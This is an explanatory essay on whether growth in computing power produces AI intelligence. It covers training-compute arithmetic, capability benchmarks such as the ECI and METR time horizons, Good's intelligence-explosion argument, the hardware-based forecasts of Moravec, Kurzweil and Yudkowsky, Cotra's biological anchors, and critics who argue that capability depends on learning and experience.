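# Does processing power turn into intelligence? Compute, training and experience in AI forecasting

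## What compute, capability, training and experience mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical, self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. The idea dates from the 1960s, and many forecasts of it start from the growth of computing power. Computers get faster at a fairly steady rate, so a forecaster can extend the curve to the year in which a machine matches and then exceeds the human brain in raw processing. Critics accept the curve but dispute the forecasts based on it. They argue that a fast machine still has to learn, and that it can learn some of what it needs only by acting in the world, where faster processing doesn't make events happen sooner. Most AI laboratories treat learning as itself a computation, and expect that using more computing for it will produce a more able system.

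The parties often talk past each other, because "computing power" covers several different things and "intelligence" covers even more.

### Training and the kinds of compute

Compute is an amount of computing work, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Processing power is the rate at which a machine does that work, in FLOP per second. Compute relates to processing power as distance does to speed, so a slow machine can do any amount of computing work given enough time.

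The AI systems at issue today are mostly neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of parameters or more. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. At the start of training the parameters are random and the output is gibberish. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, a program feeds the network recorded text, called the training data, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of tokens the network predicts text well, having absorbed much of the grammar, facts and reasoning in the training data.

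In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Nobody has to write out the right answer in advance. The attempts and their results are experience, which here means data that a learner produces by acting and observing the results, as distinct from records that others made. The time needed to gather experience depends on the task. A computer can run a piece of code and check the output in seconds, but a crop trial takes a season, however fast the computer that planned it.

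Developers usually leave a model's parameters unchanged after training. The model can still use what someone tells it during a session, which researchers call in-context learning, but this doesn't change the parameters. Continual learning, which means lasting learning after a system is deployed, is harder to achieve.

Developers use compute for three purposes. Training compute is used to adjust a model's parameters, and inference compute to run the trained model. Experiment compute is used for trial runs in which researchers look for better methods, and most of those runs never become a product. A company that doubles its stock of chips can therefore end up with a more capable model, more copies of the model it already had, or nothing visible until its researchers find a better method.

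For pretraining, a short rule gives the amount:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is approximately the number of FLOP that training uses per parameter for each token. To process a token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. A second pass, backwards through the network, works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as much computation, which adds 4. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, and if a network uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

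Take a model of 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 10 trillion tokens of text (10^13). Training needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A data centre that delivers 10^19 useful FLOP per second finishes in 6 × 10^5 seconds, or just under seven days. ("Useful" matters, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and never reach their rated speed.)

Now suppose the owner swaps in chips that are ten times faster. The same run takes about 17 hours and produces the same model. Faster chips shorten training but don't add any information to the data. For example, a model trained only on last year's text can't learn the result of last week's election from it, however much computing is used.

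To turn the faster chips into a better model, the developer has to increase something on the right-hand side of the rule. If she keeps the run at a week and splits the tenfold gain evenly, parameters and tokens each grow by the square root of ten, about 3.2 times, and she needs some 32 trillion tokens. She could also put the whole gain into parameters and reuse the old text. A larger network learns more from the same text, but each further increase in size helps less. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and compute.

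Running the finished model does not change its parameters and needs only the forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. At the same useful rate, the data centre could produce 50 million tokens a second, though real systems seldom reach that rate when they generate text.

### Two measures of capability

Capability is what a system can do, as measured by tests or by the tasks it completes. It serves as a proxy for intelligence, which nobody knows how to measure directly in machines. Two measures of capability come up often in arguments about the pace of AI.

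The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because models eventually get nearly everything on it right. To compare models over a longer period, Epoch AI links tests through models that have taken several of them. If the same models score 90% on one test and 20% on another, the second is harder, and chains of these comparisons put old and new tests on a common scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that converts an index value into an expected score.

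The scale has no natural zero or ceiling, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch compares the index to an IQ test and acknowledges that a specialised model can score low while being excellent in its own field, and that developers can tune their models to the benchmarks. The index also doesn't measure sample efficiency, which is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level. A system that needed the whole internet and one that needed a bookshelf of text would score the same if they passed the same tests.

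The other measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. For most of the tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and times the ones who succeed. For the others it relies on experts' estimates or on completion times from quality-assurance tests. It then runs each AI system on every task six times and fits a curve for the chance of success. With durations on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

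p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half. The figure describes the difficulty of tasks. It is not how long the system can run on its own, and AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. Nor does a model succeed half the time on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third and never solved another third.

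These time-horizon estimates are rough. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimate is 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He trusts the long-run slope far more than any single model's value. A later analysis by METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks in the suite, none longer than 30 hours, and found that fitting reasonable alternative curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

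The horizon also varies widely by subject. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use. More important for a dispute about experience, METR makes its tasks self-contained so that people and machines start on equal terms, which excludes what people learn over months in a job. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelance contractor, not for someone who already knows the project.

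METR has since extended the suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The main results given here come from press accounts. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that the best models now manage tasks of about a working week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on tasks in the new suite that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The same account attributes this to reinforcement learning, which has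 driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

People disagree about how far the horizon carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what the systems can do on real research tasks, citing data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally.

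The two measures at least show a similar pace of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. When the index was new, Epoch AI found that a 5-point rise corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. Those figures imply a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

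### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The classic argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, packed it into a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
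3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would in turn be better designers, and could design better machines still.
5. So once the first ultraintelligent machine exists, an intelligence explosion follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 4 is only implicit in Good's text. The philosopher David Chalmers makes it explicit in *The Singularity* (2010) by adding the condition that every machine in the series does what it is capable of. He also allows for "defeaters" such as war or a decision to stop.

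The five steps leave out where a machine's knowledge comes from. This doesn't matter in step 1, where the machine is defined as surpassing everyone at every intellectual activity and so already has the knowledge those activities require. It matters in step 4, because a design is only a plan for a machine. If the machine is the kind that learns, building it from the plan produces an untrained machine, which must acquire at least what its predecessor knew, plus something more, before it can design better machines than its predecessor could. The argument includes no estimate of how long that takes or how much data and experiment it requires.

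Good did consider learning. In the same paper, he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a large artificial neural network, taught much as a child is, with positive and negative reinforcement. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and then asking it for a better design. He did not ask whether the education might determine how fast this process could go. An editor came closer to that question in a note at the end of the essay, suggesting that human scientists might keep an advantage in some fields through experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

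Defenders of the argument can reply that a new machine need not start from nothing, because its builders can copy the old machine's records or parameters in minutes. Human children lack this advantage, though copying passes on only what someone has already found out. Defenders can also reply that learning is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would learn more from each observation than people do. That seems right, and it turns the gap in the logic into a factual question about how much observation a much better learner would still need and how fast it could get it.

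The argument for an intelligence explosion also does not depend on faster chips. Chalmers treats such an explosion as logically independent of a "speed explosion", in which faster processors help to design faster processors. He stipulates that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence.

### Necessary, sufficient or predictive

People who say that compute drives AI may mean any of three things, and they often mistake evidence for one for evidence for another.

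Compute is *necessary* for intelligence if no system can reach a given capability without some minimum amount of it. Hardly anyone denies that it is necessary in this sense. But researchers keep improving algorithmic efficiency, which means methods need less compute to reach the same performance. The minimum therefore keeps falling, so past requirements are a poor guide to future ones.

The claim that compute is *sufficient* for a capability means that enough compute will produce it, whatever else is in short supply. This is false if taken literally, because a system also needs data to learn from or a task to practise on. A more defensible version is that developers with enough compute might be able to produce what is missing, by letting systems practise in simulation or by searching through thousands of candidate methods. Whether that works depends on how much experience a computer can generate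 internally and how much has to come from outside.

The more modest *predictive* claim is that compute is a good basis for forecasts because capability has risen with it. This can hold even if compute causes only part of the rise, because the laboratories that buy more chips also gather more text, hire more researchers and run more experiments. Such forecasts remain reliable as long as these other inputs keep growing too. If one of them stalls, capability will rise more slowly than forecast, and the earlier data on compute may not show this in advance.

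We can separate the claims by imagining ten times the compute with the same data, methods and access to the world. If compute is sufficient, capability rises about as much as the historical trend implies. If compute is only a good predictor, capability rises by less, perhaps by much less. Compute could be necessary in either case.

Forecasters often use the term "effective compute", which adds to the confusion. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* defines it as the factor by which a developer would have had to scale up an older model's compute, using the algorithms of its time, to match a newer model. If the newer model used twice the compute and its algorithms require half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold, even though the chips did only twice the work. Effective compute is useful for adding up progress from different sources, but it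 cannot show that compute causes capability, because METR's definition already includes capability.

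## The projection that faster hardware brings greater intelligence

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion gives no dates. Forecasters who wanted one usually took it from computer hardware, the only part of the problem with a curve that anyone could extend. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, reduced several such forecasts to three steps:

1. Hardware will keep improving exponentially, so processing power beyond that of a human brain will be cheap within several decades.
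2. Once it is cheap, someone will probably develop the software for human-level AI within two decades.
3. So human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

The first step needs an estimate of the brain's processing power. In the second, hardware is supposed to turn into intelligence, and forecasters had much less evidence for this step than for the first.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

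The roboticist Hans Moravec had spent decades at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon getting computers to see. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, picked a piece of nervous tissue whose job he also knew how to program, the retina, and used it as a conversion rate. Circuits in the retina pick out edges and movement at about a million points of the image, ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions (basic steps such as adding two numbers) to do this once for one point. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. That gives

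10^6 points × 10 per second × 100 instructions × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. He acknowledged that this extrapolation was risky and checked it against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

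The estimate also depends on the measure used to scale up from the retina to the whole brain. In *Rise of the Robots*, written a year later, Moravec scaled by weight and got the same 10^14. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that, years before, he had scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13. The neuron counts in the 1998 paper (100 million in the retina, 100 billion in the brain) would give only 10^12.

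Errors of this size hardly change the forecast, because a factor of 100 is fewer than seven doublings and Moravec saw computer performance doubling every year in the late 1990s. He expected supercomputers to pass 10^14 within a decade, but thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. Human-like machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected before 2030. His hardware forecast was about right. In 2022 Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090, a graphics card it rates at about 8 × 10^13 FLOP per second, for $1,599.

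Moravec's evidence that faster hardware would bring greater intelligence came from the history of AI. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the machines running AI programs stayed at around a million instructions per second, because budgets shrank and researchers bought cheaper computers. Progress was poor during this period. Then the power available to a single AI program rose about 500-fold in eight years, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer cars across the country. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he concluded that "the arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power".

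The history shows that slow computers held AI back. It is less clear that fast ones were enough, since methods changed along with the machines. Moravec noted that the best programs on slow computers were hand-crafted, but that by about 100 million instructions per second, programs weighed so many factors that automatic learning could set the weights better than a programmer could. He assumed that big computers "at the factory" would do the training under human supervision, after which anyone could copy the result into any number of robots. He also expected more advanced robots to learn by rehearsing tasks in simulation, with thousands of programmers and a supply of "experience-gathering robots" needed to build the simulators.

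Unusually for a forecaster, Moravec said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some human or animal skill once their computers matched the whole brain. As an early check, he predicted that perhaps by 2010 there would be robots with lizard-like minds, running at 5 × 10^9 instructions per second, that could do almost any simple chore. Ordinary desktop processors passed that speed well before 2010, but while shops sold robots that vacuumed floors, they sold nothing like the general helper he described. By his own test, this counts against the idea that hardware is enough, at least within a few years.

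### Kurzweil's road to 2029 and 2045

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who built early systems for reading print and recognising speech, arrived at a higher figure for the brain by counting connections. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

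This is 200 times Moravec's estimate. Kurzweil, too, argued that being wrong by orders of magnitude would shift the date by only a few years.

Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. The growth was faster than exponential and had continued through five kinds of machinery, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Kurzweil concluded that when chips reached their limit, another technology would take over. Extending the curve, he projected that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains around 2049.

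He explained the curve with a small model in which computing power is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Each therefore speeds up the other, and growth is exponential. Adding the growth in spending on computers makes it faster still. He assumed that more computing produces more knowledge, and included no term for experiments, factories or anything else that might limit how fast people learn to build better machines.

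Kurzweil's well-known dates come from his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, conversing so well that judges can't tell it from a person, because he argued that both the hardware and the software would be ready by then. He dated the singularity, his word for a profound and disruptive change in human capability, to 2045 using a separate calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second. The world spends about $10^12 a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases, so each year's new machines would add 10^26 calculations per second, roughly what all living human brains do together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, and a year's new machines would have a billion times the computing power of all human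 brains.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, saw no reason to wait until the factor reached a billion. If hardware is what matters, producing machines equal to all of humanity every year should already be disruptive in the early 2030s. The date of 2045 therefore depends more on the threshold Kurzweil chose than on the curve.

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and repeated this in the book, where he called the software "even more critical". He planned to get the software by reverse engineering the brain. He expected this work to keep pace with the hardware because the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, as were the databases of what they recorded. AI Impacts observed that he never compared this progress with the hardware timetable, so his argument gives no reason to expect the software and the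 hardware to arrive together.

Kurzweil also estimated that the genome specifies the brain's initial design in about 100 million bytes, and that the brain's complexity then grows more than ten-million-fold "as we interact with the world". By these estimates, almost all the information in an adult brain comes from experience. Kurzweil argued that a scan of an adult brain would capture what its owner had learned. Machines could also read the world's literature and then gather knowledge for themselves, and whatever one machine learned, the others could copy. He did not estimate how long gathering this knowledge would take or what it would cost.

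Kurzweil's record so far is mixed. Even in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use, the RTX 4090 offers several tens of times less computation per $1,000 than he projected for 2023. His forecast for the Turing test has done better. Jones and Bergen (2025) reported that judges in five-minute text conversations picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human character, as the human 73% of the time. A five-minute chat is easier than the hours of questioning in the public bet Kurzweil made on the date, but he was much closer than most people expected in 2005. However, the software came from training on text and hardly at all from scanning brains. In the publicity for his latest book, Kurzweil still predicts human-level AI by the end of this decade and the singularity in 2045.

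### A series that ends after four years

Moravec and Kurzweil extended a curve that human engineers had produced. In *Staring Into the Singularity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a founder of the field of AI safety, asked what happens to that curve when the engineers run on the chips they design. He was seventeen when he announced the essay to an internet mailing list for technological optimists (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites*). The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had made a similar argument in 1985, but Yudkowsky's version is the one people remember, because it can be stated in a few lines.

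Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, because that is how long engineers need to work out the next doubling. Now let AI systems equal to human engineers take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. After it they think twice as fast, and the next two years' worth of thinking takes them one calendar year. The one after that takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

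Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. After each doubling, the speed relative to the start is 4/(4 − t), where t is the time elapsed in years. The speed is 4 times the original after three years, 8 times after three and a half, and a million times about two minutes before the end of the fourth year. The engineers' own pace seems normal to them, since each doubling still takes them two subjective years. Yudkowsky used an estimate of the brain's computing power and the hardware trend of the day to arrive at a date of 2021.

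The arithmetic is correct. The series needs five premises, though:

- AI systems as good as human engineers exist at the start.
- They think twice as fast whenever chips improve by a doubling.
- Thinking is the only part of chip development that takes time.
- Every doubling takes the same amount of thinking as the last.
- No physical limit stops the doublings.

The series assumes human-level AI, but 2021 was the projected date for hardware with the brain's processing power. If that hardware arrives and nobody knows how to program or train it, the series doesn't begin.

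Leitl (1996) immediately challenged the assumption about thinking speed in *Re*, a post to the same mailing list. He denied that computer power doubled every two years, and complained that the rate at which processors could fetch data from memory was hardly rising. He was too pessimistic about progress overall, but a version of his complaint came true around 2005, when processor clock speeds levelled off. Most of the gain since then has come from doing more calculations in parallel. Such hardware may make it easier to run more AI engineers than to make each one think faster, and doubling the number of engineers doesn't generally halve the time a design takes.

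The most vulnerable premise is that only thinking takes time. Suppose each two-year cycle consists of 21 months of thinking and three months of making and testing the chip, and that faster minds can't shorten those three months. The doublings then take 24, 13.5, 8.25 and 5.6 months, and never less than three. By the end of year four the engineers have completed three doublings and are eight times as fast as at the start. Growth is still impressive, but speed no longer becomes infinite. Three months is also a very low estimate, since the industry takes years to build a factory.

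Doublings may also get harder. If each takes r times as much thinking as the one before, the total time is 4/(2 − r) years for r below 2. With r at 1.5, that is eight years instead of four. At r = 2, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years. The explosion therefore still happens if returns diminish moderately. If doublings didn't get harder but physical limits stopped them after ten, the engineers would still be about a thousand times faster within four years.

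Yudkowsky came to think little of the essay, and his website now lists it among his obsolete writings. By 2010 the Singularity Institute, which he had helped to found, was sceptical of hardware forecasts in general. Its paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) described AI as "primarily a software problem that will require new insight", which Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, would not solve. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave a fuller reason for doubting such forecasts. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about algorithms, and how much computing power is needed given that knowledge. Only the first can be read from a graph, and ignorance of either of the others is enough to ruin the prediction. He still argues for an intelligence explosion, now on the basis of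 human evolution.

### Faster minds, better minds and late software

The series is a pure case of what Chalmers called a "speed explosion", since the engineers at the end are no cleverer than those at the beginning. It is hard to say how much speed alone is worth. A mediocre mathematician given a thousand years might prove a great deal, or might keep repeating the same failed approaches.

Chalmers thought that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion would work well together. If each machine can design a successor in two subjective years that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, then both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. The doubling of speed explains why this takes only four years, but no trend in hardware provides the 10% gain in intelligence.

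Shulman and Sandberg asked what follows if hardware forecasters are right about chips but wrong about when the software will arrive. They argued that a late arrival would make AI more alarming. If the first human-level program needs a $100 million computer and exists as soon as the computer does, its owners can run only one or two copies until prices fall. If the software instead comes 20 years late, and prices halve every two years in the meantime, the same computer costs about $100,000, and $100 million buys a thousand of them. The first human-level AI would then have a large workforce of copies, or run much faster than people, from its first day.

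In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg summarizes the argument that a singularity that comes early, while hardware is still the constraint, is likely to be slower and more predictable than one that comes late. The Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* raises the same worry about a late singularity, that the "secret sauce" of AI might be found when the processing power to run a human is already "cheap and plentiful".

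In this argument, hardware determines how abrupt the change will be rather than when it will come. The argument also holds up fairly well against the objection that a machine has to learn. If one system goes through slow, expensive training, its owners can copy the result a thousand times without paying for the training again.

Even the most enthusiastic singularity writers seldom claimed that faster hardware alone would produce greater intelligence. Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the term "singularity" in its present sense, treated hardware as a precondition. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he thought it "probably foolish" to expect human-level machines before there was hardware as powerful as a brain. In later talks, he also worried that software might fail to keep up. These forecasters did share the second step of the hardware argument, that software would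 follow cheap hardware within a few decades. This is a claim about how researchers respond to better tools, and it can be true even if nobody can say which idea will work.

### Biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil compared the processing power of a machine with that of a brain. Processing power is a rate, so it leaves out learning. A newborn's brain may run as fast as an adult's, but a newborn can do almost no work that an employer would pay for. In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra compared total amounts of computation instead. She estimated how much training compute the methods of 2020 would need to produce an AI model with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Nobody had built such a model, so she took her estimates from biology and called them anchors.

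Her lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. A brain does perhaps 10^15 FLOP per second, and 10^9 seconds is about 32 years, so

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The result was surprisingly low. OpenAI had just used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, so by the raw estimate, training a machine equivalent to an adult human would take only about three times as much compute.

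Cotra raised the raw figure by several orders of magnitude, because the learning methods of 2020 were much less efficient than a child's, and still gave this anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. A child also starts with a brain that evolution has shaped to learn, so some of the learning has been done in advance. A separate anchor, given 10% of the weight, accounts for this by adding up the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP.

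Cotra put 65% of the weight on three anchors that combine the brain's size with scaling laws. She assumed a model that does somewhat more computing per second than a brain, and used the scaling laws to estimate how many examples it must learn from. The three anchors differ in how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on its performance. Training takes many orders of magnitude more computation when feedback takes weeks or years rather than seconds or minutes, because the model has to run all that time to learn from a single example.

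Cotra's forecast comes closer than any other hardware forecast to including experience, but it measures experience in FLOP, as the compute used to run the model while it waits for a result. For a simulated task, that may be all the experience requires. A task in the world also takes time to produce a result, and Cotra's totals assume that developers can supply enough suitable tasks. She forecast even odds that sufficient compute would be affordable by about 2050, and in 2022 she moved her personal estimate for transformative AI to about 2040.

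GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a test of the raw lifetime figure. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the estimate for one childhood. METR's January 2026 figures put the model's 50% time horizon at 3.5 minutes, meaning that it is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts that long.

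The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4, because a 32-year-old who has never programmed would also do badly on METR's tasks, and GPT-4 had wider knowledge of medicine, law and foreign languages than any individual. But people do learn to program within those 32 years and then carry out projects that last for months, which GPT-4 could not do even with 20 times the compute.

The result also depends on the estimate of the brain's processing speed. At Moravec's 10^14 operations per second, a childhood comes to 10^23 operations, and GPT-4's training used 200 times as many. Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 gives 2 × 10^25, almost exactly what GPT-4 used. Cotra drew on a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy by Joseph Carlsmith, who thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would match the brain's abilities "given the right software", but took values up to 10^17 seriously. At 10^17, GPT-4's training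 used a fifth as many operations as a childhood. A defender of the raw figure can therefore still support it by assuming a high enough speed for the brain.

The likelier explanation is that GPT-4 got far less out of each FLOP than a child does, which Cotra's adjustment already allowed for. The test result is therefore consistent with her forecast, but not with simply equating a lifetime's compute with an adult's abilities. The size of her adjustment is an estimate of how much worse the machine is at learning, which chip prices don't measure.

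## The argument that intelligence has to be acquired

In 1950, before anyone had a hardware trend to extrapolate, Alan Turing treated machine intelligence as a matter of learning. Later critics of the hardware forecasts added that skill requires a body, that making discoveries means waiting for experiments, and that most of what people can do depends on the civilisation around them. If these arguments are right, a machine needs experience. To cast doubt on an intelligence explosion, the critics must also make the harder case that a machine can't get that experience quickly.

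### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed what is now called the Turing test and asked how to build a machine that could pass it. He thought the hardware was nearly good enough. He guessed that the test would require no more than 10^9 binary digits of storage, half the contents of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He also thought faster machines were probably unnecessary, because the electronic parts of 1950 worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The difficulty was writing the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits a day, so 10^9 digits would take sixty programmers fifty years, if they discarded nothing.

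Turing looked for a quicker way. He reasoned that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. A programmer could therefore write a program for a child's mind, which Turing hoped would contain "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educate it. He assumed that the education would take about as much work as a human child's.

The search for a good design also depends on education, because the only way to judge a child machine is to teach it, see how well it learns, and then try another. Turing compared this process with evolution, but expected it to go faster because an experimenter can trace a weakness to its cause. Still, if every candidate needs years of schooling before anyone can judge it, each step takes years. Good left this delay out of his argument for an intelligence explosion.

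Turing also noticed that the teaching method limits how fast the machine can learn. A teacher who can only reward and punish can pass on no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. Turing wrote that a child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed". The machine therefore needs a language. He thought it could do without legs or eyes, because Helen Keller, deaf and blind from early childhood, had shown that education works if teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

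The best reply accepts Turing's point that a machine needs an education, but disputes that it has to take as long as a childhood. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens has processed roughly 100,000 times as much text, so it learns far less efficiently than a child, but a large data centre can complete the training in about a week. This speed depends on people having already written the lessons down.

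### Pixie dust and bodies

In 2008 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* asked scientists and technologists about the singularity. The psychologist Steven Pinker compared it to jet-pack commuting and underwater cities, and said that sheer processing power is not "pixie dust" that solves every problem. He was right that compute isn't sufficient, since a faster computer running the wrong program only reaches the wrong answer sooner, but Kurzweil and Vinge had also said that hardware wasn't enough.

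Pinker gave a fuller reason ten years later in his book *Enlightenment Now*. He argued that people gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against reality, and that running an algorithm faster is no substitute. Defenders of the hardware view can answer that a computer can also propose and test explanations, wherever it has access to the test. It often has that access in mathematics and programming, but mostly lacks it in medicine.

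The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more detailed objection to the AI of the 1960s and 1970s, which worked from explicit rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that people understand situations through a background familiarity that comes from having bodies, needs and a culture, and that nobody can write out as rules. With his brother Stuart he later described how skill develops. A new driver changes gear at the speed her instructor tells her to, but with experience she comes to draw on thousands of earlier occasions and may be unable to say what rule she follows. In their account, people rely on rules until they have enough experience to do without them, so a machine that has only rules never gets past the beginner's stage.

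This was a good criticism of the programs Dreyfus had in mind. It applies much less to neural networks, whose parameters a training program adjusts case by case, in roughly the way the brothers thought experts learn. Language models have also learned a good deal of common sense from text, without a body. When Dreyfus reissued the book in 1992, he accepted that his argument about rules might not apply to neural networks, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do without a human-like body and human needs.

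Turing's example of Helen Keller doesn't show that intelligence can be acquired without a body. Keller could not see or hear, but she first understood what a word was when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Text is full of reports by people with bodies, and how far such reports can replace having a body is an empirical question. They replace most of what a body provides for conversation, but so far much less of what it provides for handling objects.

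### Discovery at the world's pace

The journalist Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, agrees that machines can probably become smarter than people. In 2008 he coined the word *Thinkism* for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagined people recognising the first smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and wrote that "not much" would happen the next day. He was responding to a scenario in which such an AI takes a few hours to work out how to design proteins, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives the parts of a self-assembling nanomachine by courier.

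Kelly argues that many problems, such as why cells age, can't be solved by reading everything published and thinking hard, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Someone has to run experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because they can go no faster than the cells' metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than the real thing, but researchers have to check them against the real thing, which runs at its normal speed. Kelly concludes that a superhuman AI would speed up science, perhaps a great deal, but would not produce instant results.

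A reader of Kelly objects that economists, biologists and astrophysicists already work with detailed digital models of their subjects, so experimenting on a model becomes a kind of thinking. The history of protein structures partly supports both sides. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory work could, in minutes or hours where an experiment might take months. Kelly's critics can cite that speed, but AlphaFold's developers trained it on some 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out one at a time over half a century.

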